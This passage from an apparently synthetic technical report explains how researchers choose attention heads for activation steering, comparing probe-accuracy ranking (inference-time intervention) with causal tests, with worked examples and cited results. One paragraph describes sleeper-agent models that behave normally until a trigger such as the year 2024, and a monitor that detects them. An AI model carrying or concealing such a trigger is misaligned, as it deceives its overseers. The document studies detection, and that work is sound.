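# Choosing which attention heads to steer: probe accuracy versus causal mediation

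## What are attention heads, probes and steering vectors?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, don't change, and the user can turn the edits off at any time. Researchers have steered models towards and away from refusing requests, agreeing with the user and writing in a particular style. A large model has thousands of components that could be edited, so researchers have to choose among them.

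Many of these components are attention heads, the parts of the model that move information from one word to another. One common rule for choosing which heads to steer is to pick those whose activity best allows a simple classifier to predict the behaviour. Another is to pick those that change the output most when someone changes their activity. The two rules can select different heads because of how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, passes information along.

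### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then selects one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the model runs once for each token in the reply.

Each token begins as a vector (a list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 of them. Each layer adds its output to the vector, and the running total at a token position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds a result back, while the stream itself does no processing. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into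 one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

A layer has two parts. The attention heads run in parallel and bring in information from other token positions. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small network, then processes each position by itself. At any one position the layer turns the stream x into

x_next = x + Σ W_O a + MLP output

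The sum runs over the heads of the layer. Each head's activation, a, is a short vector, and the head's output matrix, W_O, converts it into a vector as long as the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations, in which the MLP works on x plus the heads' contributions. The short formula also leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the stream that modern models apply before each part of a layer.

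A head computes its activation in two steps. First, it assigns weights to the current position and every earlier one, and these weights add up to one. Then it multiplies the stream at each of those positions by another of its matrices and takes the weighted average of the results. Suppose the prompt is "Respond in verse. What is truth?" and a head at the final question mark puts a weight of 0.9 on the token "verse". Its activation then consists mostly of what it extracts from "verse", so some information about the instruction has moved to the last position before the reply.

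A head's activation usually has 64 or 128 numbers, according to Elhage and colleagues, while the stream has hundreds in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. So each head writes into a narrow part of the stream. What it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it, and later layers may or may not respond to it. A head affects the output directly through its own term in the final sum, which raises or lowers the scores of some tokens, and indirectly by influencing every later head and MLP that takes the altered stream as input.

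### Reading an activation with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from an activation. To build one for a single head, a researcher runs the model on many labelled texts, records the head's activation on each, and fits one weight for each number in the activation. Given a new activation, the probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability that the label applies.

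The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, because a classifier can learn quirks of the examples it was fitted on. The share it gets right is its validation accuracy. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this for every head of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They assembled 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They recorded each head's activation at the last token of the answer, fitted the probes on four fifths of the pairs and validated them on the rest. For many heads, the probe did no better than guessing, which gives 50%. The probe for the best head, in the 14th layer, reached 83.3%.

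Truth, as this benchmark defines it, is therefore decodable from that head, meaning that a probe can predict it from the head's activation. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) cites studies in which classifiers extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so chance can be too low a baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

### Adding a vector

Steering needs something to add to the activation. A popular choice is the difference-in-means vector: the average activation on examples with the concept, minus the average on examples without it. With v for this vector and α for the steering strength, the edit is

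a_new = a + αv

In a toy example, a head's activation has only two numbers. It averages (3, 1) on prompts that ask for verse and (1, 1) on prompts that ask for prose, so v, the difference, is (2, 0). One prose prompt might give (1.2, 0.7). With α = 1, the edit changes this to (3.2, 0.7), an ordinary value for a verse prompt, but with α = 5 it gives (11.2, 0.7), which is far from anything in the examples.

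Steering a head adds one fixed vector, αW_O v, to the residual stream at that layer and position, because W_O(a + αv) = W_O a + αW_O v. Any effect on the text depends on how the later layers and the final matrix process that vector. Layer normalisation rescales the whole stream, so a very large addition shrinks the share of everything else in the input to the next part of the model.

Values of α are not comparable across papers, because the same number can mean a small change to the activations in one set-up and a large change in another. Li and colleagues measure α in standard deviations of the head's activations along the chosen direction, whereas *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the unscaled difference in means by α.

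### Which direction, how strongly, and where

Steering a model involves three choices, which papers often present as a single method. The first is the direction, which can be the difference in means, the weights of a trained probe, or a vector trained for the purpose. The second is the strength, α. Li and colleagues had no theoretical argument for the best value and recommend trial and error, since a user who cares only about reducing falsehoods will want a larger α than one who also wants helpful replies. The third choice, and the subject of this report, is the location: which layers, which type of component, which heads and how many of them.

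Where a steering vector is applied can matter a lot, even when its direction is computed the same way. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports an example involving sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with its user. Steering the attention heads reduced how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user challenged it. Steering the MLPs helped less and sometimes did worse than the baseline.

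Inference-time intervention (ITI), the method of Li and colleagues, ranks heads by probe accuracy, shifts the top ones along a direction, and tunes the strength. If ITI works, the reason may be a good ranking, or a direction good enough to work from many different heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues varied these choices independently. They combined each of five ways of choosing heads (one of them random) with each of three ways of steering, ten strengths and twelve settings for the share of heads, from 1% to all of them, for a total of 16,200 experiments over three tasks and three models. Raising the strength or the share of heads helped up to a point that differed by task, after which success levelled off and then dropped. Comparing two sets of heads at one fixed strength could therefore favour either set by accident, so a fair comparison has to search over strengths for both.

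### Observing and intervening

In a house with a thermometer and a thermostat, the thermometer's reading tracks the room's temperature almost perfectly, but holding a lighter under it raises the reading without warming the room. The thermostat's dial predicts the temperature less well, because someone may have left a window open, but turning it up still warms the room. Someone who chose which device to adjust by how well each predicts the temperature would pick the thermometer.

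In a language model, a head's activation can also predict a behavior without causing it. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model refuses a request because of a concept of toxicity or because of a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group. Suppose that one head's activation tracks only the mention of such groups, and that in the researcher's examples, the requests the model refuses mention them more often than the requests it accepts. A probe on this head will predict refusals well. To learn whether the head contributes to the refusals, the researcher has to change its activation and see whether the refusals change. If the model refuses based on other information, carried by other heads, the refusals will continue.

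Statisticians use different notation for observation and intervention. A probe estimates the probability of a refusal given that the activation is observed to have the value a. The probability of a refusal given do(a) applies when someone sets the activation to a, regardless of the value the prompt would have produced. Researchers who rank heads causally use interventions of this kind to estimate a head's indirect effect, which is the part of the effect of changing the prompt that reaches the output through that head.

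A probe's score does not depend on what the model does after the head being probed. Belinkov attributes this problem to training the two separately. The model is trained first, and the probe then learns from its stored activations without reference to the model's own task. If every layer after the head were deleted, a probe for whether a given text is true would score the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter, which interventions can then test. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives much the same advice.

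Monitoring a model for danger requires only an activation that correlates with the danger, whereas steering requires one that causes the behavior. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The detector used a difference-in-means vector, computed from prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous. It scored each new activation by how far it pointed along that vector. Given one prompt with the trigger and one without, it would score the one with the trigger higher more than 99% of the time.

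If adding a vector changes the model's behaviour, Barez and colleagues count this as evidence that the activation influences the behaviour, which is what matters when choosing where to steer. But they caution that the vector may disturb several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Behaviour in one token and behaviour across a whole reply

Testing whether an intervention changed a behaviour requires measuring that behaviour, and some behaviours are far easier to measure than others. If a question offers the answers A and B, the researcher can compare the probability of the token "A" with and without the edit. Earlier work on steering often relied on similarly short signals. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues cite one study that used the appearance of the word "wedding" and another that used the phrase "As an AI", with which many refusals begin.

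No single word shows that a reply is verse. The paper's opening example is the question "What is time?", with an instruction to reply in verse or in prose. The verse reply begins "River without end, time flows silent through", and the prose reply begins "Time is the unstoppable flow of events". The first word doesn't settle which is which, since "River" could also open a geography lesson and "Time" a sonnet. The first reply is verse because of its rhythm, imagery and line breaks, which build up over the whole text. A long-form behaviour is a property of this kind, spread over many tokens of a response. Sycophancy is another example. Whether a critique of a haiku flatters a writer who has just said they love it depends on which faults the critique mentions and how many, not on any particular word.

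For such behaviours, a researcher can have people or a second language model judge the finished text. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues consider this expensive, subjective and hard to relate to particular activations. A researcher can also use the model's own probabilities, because a language model assigns a probability to a complete reply as well as to a single token. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make a reply with probability 0.18. An edit that favours verse should raise the probability of a verse reply relative to a prose one, even if it barely changes the probability of the first word. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues look for such edits at attention heads because heads carry information between tokens and can therefore affect the whole reply.

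## How does probe ranking choose which heads to steer?

Li and colleagues developed inference-time intervention (ITI) on LLaMA-7B. Later papers that rank heads by probe accuracy often copy their procedure, including the number of heads steered.

### From labelled answers to a ranking

The labels come from TruthfulQA, which lists several correct and several incorrect answers to each question. For the question "What happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds?", "Nothing happens" is correct and "You grow watermelons in your stomach" is incorrect. People wrote these answers, so the probes learn from text that the model processed but did not generate.

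The last token, where Li and colleagues record the activations, is the first position from which a head can draw on the whole answer. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one pair yields 1,024 activations, each with 128 numbers. Every head then gets its own probe, a logistic regression:

probability that the answer is true = sigmoid(w · a)

Here a is the head's activation, w is a list of 128 weights fitted for that head, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. ITI ranks the heads by their probes' validation accuracy and steers the top K.

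Steering has to be tested on questions that played no part in the fitting, so the paper uses two-fold cross-validation. One half of the questions, split 4:1 between fitting and validation, is used to fit the probes, rank the heads and compute the directions. The other half is used to test steering. The halves then swap roles.

Because each head is scored separately, two heads that carry the same information can both make the top K, even if the second adds nothing to the first. The scores can also be very close together. IBM's *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)*, a worked example for the company's steering software, repeats the procedure on LLaMA-7B and finds a different best head from the original paper's. This head is in layer 17 and has an accuracy of 79.7%, while the next nine all fall between 76.2% and 77.2%. With about 1,200 validation examples (a fifth of the original 5,918 pairs),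 the standard error of an accuracy near 77% is about 1.2 percentage points, so a different random split could easily reorder those nine heads.

On an easier task, the ranking can fail because too many heads tie for the top score. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ITI to make Qwen3-8B follow simple instructions such as writing in lowercase. They had 40 validation examples per instruction, and the probes on between 643 and 745 of the model's 1,152 heads classified all 40 correctly. ITI had to choose 48 of these heads, so the software's tie-breaking rule determined which ones.

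### The shift

Once the ranking has settled which heads to steer, each of them needs a direction. ITI changes the activation of a selected head to

a_new = a + ασθ

and leaves the other heads alone. The symbol θ stands for the direction, a vector of length one in the head's own 128-number space. The standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, over the question-answer pairs, is σ. It puts heads with large and small activations on a common scale, so that a single strength, α, can serve for all of them. The model repeats the edit at every token it generates.

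Li and colleagues compared four candidates for θ:

- the weights of the head's probe, w, scaled to length one;
- the difference in means between true and false pairs, which they call the "mass mean shift";
- a direction from Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts;
- a random direction, as a control.

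The difference in means worked best. The probe weights and CCS gave smaller improvements, and random directions had almost no effect.

The probe's own weights did worse even though they are fitted to separate true from false. This can happen when the probe uses part of the activation only to cancel noise. Suppose a head's activation has two numbers. The second is pure noise, and the first is the same noise plus 1 for a true answer or minus 1 for a false one. The best classifier subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). But true and false answers differ on average only in the first number, so the difference in means points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights would also push the second number down, although it has nothing to do with truth. Li and colleagues remark in an appendix that the direction most correlated with truth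 may not be the one with a causal effect. They therefore tested alternative directions by their effect on the model's answers, but they still chose heads by probe accuracy.

Li and colleagues swept over the two remaining settings, K and α, and chose K = 48, just under 5% of the heads, and α = 15. This α shifts each selected head by 15σ. When about half the pairs are true, the average activations for true and false answers can't be more than about 2σ apart, because a wider gap would itself make σ larger. A shift of 15σ is therefore more than seven times the distance between the two averages, so ITI pushes a head far past the value it would have had on a true answer.

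### What the original experiments found

The main measure on TruthfulQA is the share of answers that are true multiplied by the share that are informative. Without the second factor, a model could get a perfect score by replying "I have no comment" to every question. With K = 48 and α = 15, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. It raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. These 2023 results come from small models that are now far behind the frontier, but they established that steering a few dozen heads can change how a model answers open-ended questions.

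Probe accuracies don't establish that the ranking found the right few dozen heads to steer. To measure how much the other heads add to the best one, Li and colleagues joined the activations of all 1,024 heads into one vector and fitted a single probe to it. This probe was 84.4% accurate, compared with 83.3% for the best single head, so the other 1,023 heads together added about one percentage point. Either the best head contains most of what a linear probe can extract about truth, or many heads carry overlapping information about it.

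They then compared the usual top-K selection with two alternatives. In the first, they steered every head. In the second, they used the joint probe, which has one coefficient for each number in each head's activation, and steered only the numbers with the largest coefficients, whichever heads they were in. To check for side effects, they measured cross-entropy, which rises when the model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the unsteered model's.

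Steering every head did worse than steering only the top heads. Steering individual activation values produced more true answers than steering whole heads, but it did much more damage to the model's other output, as measured by cross-entropy and KL divergence. Li and colleagues chose to steer whole heads and presented this choice as a heuristic.

This is decent evidence that steering a small set of heads works better than steering all of them. It is weaker evidence for choosing those heads by probe accuracy, because the top 48 heads are both fewer than the full 1,024 and the ones with the best probes. Perhaps steering any 48 heads would have worked better than steering all of them, simply because it disturbs the model less. A test with 48 random heads would separate the two explanations, and a test with 48 heads chosen for their effect on the answers would show whether a better choice was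 available. The paper includes neither test, and its comparison with random directions controls only for the direction in which the heads are moved, not for which heads are moved.

The missing control matters all the more because, as *COMPASS* (2026) points out, anyone can compute a difference in means for a head, whether or not its output affects what the model generates. ITI's steering step therefore wouldn't reveal that its selection step had picked a bad head. A later study, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), did compare selected heads with random ones. It tried to steer models towards correct reasoning, choosing heads by how well a difference-in-means direction separated the two classes. Neither the chosen heads nor the random ones helped consistently, so the comparison can't show which selection is better.

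### Why the method spread

Researchers probably rank heads by probe accuracy largely because it takes little computation and labor. One run of the model on a question-answer pair yields the activations of all its heads, so 5,918 runs of LLaMA-7B supply the data for all 1,024 probes. Each probe has only 128 weights and is quick to fit. Measuring every head's effect on every pair by changing one head at a time would take about six million runs, though faster approximations exist. Ranking by probes also requires no generated text and nobody to grade it.

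The data are also easy to collect. Some steering methods need matched pairs of examples that differ only in the behaviour of interest, but ITI works with two unpaired sets of different sizes. IBM's example uses 2,539 true texts and 3,252 false ones. According to IBM, the same method works for any two-way distinction with labelled examples, such as toxic and non-toxic text or formal and informal writing, as long as a linear probe can separate the classes in at least some heads. Because every head gets a score, the researcher doesn't need a prior theory of where in the model the behaviour originates.

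According to IBM's page, the low-ranked heads are left out because steering them "would essentially just introduce noise". The whole ranking rests on that assumption, and the example doesn't test it. Steering the top 48 heads raised the share of questions on which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability from 27.5% to 34.0%. But 797 of the 817 questions scored had also been used to fit the probes and directions, so some of the gain may not carry over to new questions. The effect also varied by topic, with the share rising from 27% to 73% on superstitions and falling from 47% to 7% on questions that invite confusion between places.

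By 2026 ITI had become a standard baseline for new techniques, on tasks beyond truthfulness that included mathematics and long responses. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) follows the original method closely, with a logistic regression for each head, a ranking by validation accuracy and a difference-in-means direction. Results vary widely between models. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) applied ITI to toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. ITI cut a Mistral model's toxicity score from 0.237 to 0.102 but raised a DeepSeek model's from 0.241 to 0.332. The DeepSeek model's sycophancy score improved from 57.0 to 37.4, while a Llama model's barely changed. These scores depend on the steering direction as well as the choice of heads.

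### Do better probes find better heads?

In *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention*, Hoscilowicz, Wiacek and colleagues (2024) base their method on the assumption that the more accurate the probe on a head, the more of the desired knowledge the head contains. They therefore expect improving the probes to lead to a more appropriate choice of heads.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues made two changes to ITI. They replaced logistic regression with a small neural network that has one hidden layer, which can pick up patterns that a weighted sum misses. Larger networks did worse, probably because TruthfulQA is too small to train them without overfitting. They also averaged activations over several tokens, whereas the original method uses only the last token of the answer. The best combination was four tokens for the probe and six for the direction.

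Tests of the method used LLaMA-2-7B and multiple-choice questions. The main score, MC1, is the share of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than any incorrect answer.

| Method | MC1 (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.54 | 0.00 |
| Original ITI | 36.35 | 0.40 |
| ITI with the non-linear probe only | 40.75 | 1.40 |
| ITI with averaging over tokens only | 42.96 | 0.25 |
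| Both changes (non-linear ITI) | 50.19 | 0.43 |

The full method gained almost 14 percentage points over ITI, or 38% in relative terms (the abstract gives "over 16%", which doesn't match the table). It also beat ITI on three other question sets by smaller margins. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 44.27%, compared with 40.34% for ITI and 41.20% for the unsteered model.

The rows where only the probe changes give the most direct evidence about the assumption. The steering direction is still a difference in means, so if K and α stay the same, a new probe can affect the result only by changing which heads are selected. The non-linear probe added 4.4 points when both versions used the last token and 7.2 points when both averaged over several tokens, as we would expect if better probes find better heads. The effect of averaging is harder to interpret because it changes both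 the probe and the direction, although Hoscilowicz and colleagues report that it mattered more for the probe.

The rows are hard to compare because the amount of steering also varies between them. With the non-linear probe alone, the KL divergence is 1.40, more than three times ITI's. Either K and α were different, or the new heads disturb the model more at the same settings, and the table doesn't show which. Hoscilowicz and colleagues partly address this by plotting MC1 against KL divergence for many settings, and non-linear ITI scores higher on MC1 than ITI at every level of KL divergence. But that plot compares the two complete methods, which differ in the tokens used as well as the probe.

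Even a clean comparison would only show that one set of probe-selected heads works better than another. The study doesn't test random heads or heads chosen for their causal effect, so the original ranking may simply have been a weak starting point. It also covers only one model and only multiple-choice questions, which don't require the model to write its own answer.

Another reason to doubt that the assumption holds in general is that a non-linear probe can succeed on a head that gives ITI no direction to steer along. Suppose that a head's activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for true answers and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for false ones. A small network can learn to classify every answer correctly by checking whether the two numbers have the same sign. Yet the average is (0, 0) for both classes, so the difference in means is zero and ITI has no direction to add. A linear probe would do no better than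 chance on this head, so the head would rightly rank low. Real heads are unlikely to be so extreme, but the example shows that a more powerful probe can raise a head's rank without making the head any more useful for steering. Hoscilowicz and colleagues also found that their probe reached high accuracy on more heads than a linear one did, which makes accuracy less useful for choosing among them.

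High linear-probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering will help either. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) reports an ITI-style experiment on a dataset of social norms in which the best head in a Llama model had a validation accuracy of 78.5%, about the same as the 79.7% in IBM's example. Steering the selected heads produced no gain in the Llama model, although IBM's model had improved.

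## Why can a head that predicts a behaviour fail to change it?

The effect of steering a head depends on what the rest of the model does with the head's output, while a probe's accuracy depends only on the head's activations. A probe can therefore predict a behaviour accurately from a head even when steering that head barely changes the behaviour.

### The effect of a small push

Let S be a score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a verse reply minus that of a prose reply. Steering a head adds αW_O v to the residual stream x at one layer and position. If this addition is small, S changes roughly in proportion to it:

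S(x + αW_O v) ≈ S(x) + α g·(W_O v)

The vector g is the gradient of S at that point in the stream. Each entry of g is the rate at which S changes as the matching entry of the stream increases and the later layers respond normally. The dot product g·(W_O v) is the first-order effect on S of steering the head with α = 1.

Suppose two classes are equally common, their means are a distance d apart, and the activations in each class are normally distributed around their mean with the same standard deviation, s, in every direction. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of Φ(d/(2s)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Neither g nor W_O appears in this formula.

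In this example, two heads each have an activation made of two numbers. W_O is the identity matrix, so each head writes its activation into the stream unchanged. g is (0, 1), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis.

| Head | Difference in means, v | Probe accuracy | Effect, g·(W_O v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | Φ(2) = 97.7% | 0 |
| B | (0, 0.5) | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% | 0.5 |

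Ranking heads by probe accuracy selects head A, but steering head A doesn't change the score. The score depends only on the second number, and head A's steering vector changes only the first. A larger α doesn't help, because the vector's second entry is zero and stays zero when multiplied by α.

The effect can also have the wrong sign. If head B's output matrix reversed the sign of everything the head wrote, the probe would still be 69.1% accurate, but steering towards the behaviour would lower the score by 0.5. *COMPASS* warns of both problems and replaces probe accuracy with a score close to g·(W_O v). In place of g, it uses a vector that points towards the tokens that typically begin correct answers. The method computes this vector from the model's final matrix alone, ignoring the layers between the head and the output. Those layers may transform what an early head writes, so the scores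 aren't comparable between heads at very different depths, and the method picks heads only from a narrow band of layers near the end.

The first-order formula is an approximation that holds for small pushes, and ITI's shift of 15 standard deviations is large. A push that large can reach a region where the later layers respond differently, so a head with a first-order effect of zero may still change the text. The gradient also varies between prompts and between positions in a reply. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why probe ranking can fail than for predicting exactly what a strong push will do.

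### Information that later layers do not use

In the example, head A fails because the later layers don't use the direction it writes in. A trained model can carry information it never uses because training rewards good predictions and does little to remove information that doesn't harm them.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can detect information that a network doesn't need, by training networks on tasks where a chosen property could not help. In the simplest task, the network received two strings of letters and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, always after the first letter, so its presence was irrelevant to the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" in the network's activations well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well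 but retained less information about the "c", which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have spare capacity.

They found the same with real sentences. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference. One set of networks was trained only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not distinguish the answers. Another set was trained on equally many ordinary pairs. For one type of network, a probe for tense was 82.8% accurate after past-tense training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, the accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%, still above chance.

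These networks were older designs without attention heads. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test on BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. They removed a property from BERT's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this on what remained until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

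The table gives results for BERT's last layer, where its word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
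| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information seriously damaged BERT's performance, but removing phrase boundaries did not, although a probe could read them with about 84% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer depend on them at the last one.

In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The information is therefore slightly useful in that setting, though far less than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

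Across all six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The removals also ranged from 22 directions for phrase ends to 738 for grammatical relations, out of the 768 dimensions of a BERT activation. The phrase-boundary result is stronger evidence than the correlation because it has its own control and shows directly that a property can be easy to decode yet have almost no effect on the output.

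### Copies of information that acts elsewhere

A head can also carry information that the model uses but gets from somewhere else. Suppose two heads copy the instruction "in verse" to the last position of a prompt. The first writes it in a direction that later layers use to choose words, and the second writes it in a direction that nothing later uses. A probe may be equally accurate on both. If the prompt asks for prose, steering the second head towards verse doesn't change the first head's output, so the model continues to write prose.

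Evidence that a model uses a concept doesn't show that it uses the copy in any particular head. In this situation, removing the instruction from the whole model would change the output a great deal, and a researcher could easily mistake that for evidence that steering the second head would work.

Heads often seem to hold overlapping information, which may be why ITI's joint probe on all the heads was barely more accurate than the probe on the best one. BERT can also recover information that a researcher has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of its first seven layers, with the words visible, new probes on the later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. Removing it from a layer in the upper half lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. The removal deletes only what a linear probe can find, so later layers may rebuild the property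 from what remains. A head chosen for its accurate probe may therefore be one of several places where the model stores or can reconstruct the same information.

### Labels that go with something else

A probe may also detect a correlate of the concept instead of the concept itself, as in the earlier example of refusals and demographic groups. A correlate can distort the steering direction too. If the true answers in a dataset tend to be longer than the false ones, the difference-in-means vector will point partly towards length, so steering along it may produce longer answers that are no more accurate. Validation examples from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because length predicts the label there too. Recording activations at the end of a finished text carries a similar risk, because a head may respond to line breaks already in the text without having helped to produce them.

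*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a Llama model follows short stories, reports two possible confounds. Stories about animals often featured talking animals, so "animals" and "magic" tended to occur together. The model's activations also encoded how far the story had progressed, so if most of the stories ended happily, a probe for happiness could do fairly well just by detecting the ending.

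Researchers who used probes to study grammar faced an early version of this problem. A probe for parts of speech might succeed because the activation represents grammar, or because the activation identifies the word and the probe has memorised which part of speech goes with each word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a control task to measure this memorisation. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag from a set of 45 and keeps it wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always be tag 12 and "ran" always tag 31. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

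On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The gap between the two, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have achieved much of its accuracy on the real task by memorising words. This is a reason for caution with methods that rank heads by non-linear probes, although text-level labels such as true and false leave less room for memorising single words.

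Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. A linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%). But the probe's selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify there. Hewitt and Liang left open which layer represents parts of speech better. Someone choosing a layer by accuracy alone would have picked the first for a difference of 0.6 points.

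Control tasks assume that activations contain nothing about random tags, so any success in predicting those tags should be due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this assumption after its own prompt-based probe reached 74.5% on a random-tag task. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that probe was the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested it was the most selective.

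Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the confound that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that take an activation from a model's written reasoning and predict whether patching it into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. One of the controls shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position and trains a new probe on them. All 50 original probes in the main analysis beat the probes trained on shuffled labels, so position alone couldn't explain their accuracy.

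These controls make a probe's accuracy easier to interpret, but they don't measure g or W_O, so a probe can pass all of them on a head whose output has no effect on the text.

### Pushes that later layers undo

Later layers may cancel a change to a head's output, even if the head writes in a direction that matters. Researchers first noticed such cancellation when they removed parts of a model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in language models during factual recall and found that another layer would compensate, an effect known as self-repair. Self-repair happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could have explained the compensation.

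Steering adds to a head's output instead of removing it, so self-repair after a removal is only indirect evidence about steering. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly cancel each other even without an intervention. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, the average similarity between adjacent layers was about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

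A similarity of −0.2 means that if two adjacent layers add vectors of equal length, the second removes only about a fifth of what the first wrote. But this is an average, and directions differ widely. Patrawala and colleagues found some directions in which the next layer cancels a change almost completely, and a smaller set in which it reinforces the change. When they altered the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction to match. They suggest this may be why steering often needs such large vectors.

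The first-order formula can include this response. Suppose steering adds a small vector δ to the stream, and the next layer responds by adding Jδ, where J is a matrix that describes the layer's response to small changes. If g′ is the gradient of the score after that layer, the effect of the push is

g′·(δ + Jδ)

When Jδ = −δ, the layer cancels the push, so the effect is zero. A gradient computed through the whole model includes this cancellation, but a shortcut that skips the later layers, such as the *COMPASS* score, leaves it out.

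The study by Bigelow and colleagues seems to contain an example of a push being undone, though in the residual stream rather than in single heads. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short stories one sentence at a time and, after each sentence, asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the residual stream at the last token of the story so far, before the model had seen the question. They chose layer 9 because the probes did about as well there as at any other layer, with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

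Adding the probe's weights to the residual stream at a single layer did not change the ratings. To find out why, Bigelow and colleagues applied their happiness probes to the later layers of the steered model. The predicted happiness rose at the steered layer, then returned to normal within a few layers, which they attribute to self-repair. When they steered every layer from 7 to 14, the increase lasted to the output.

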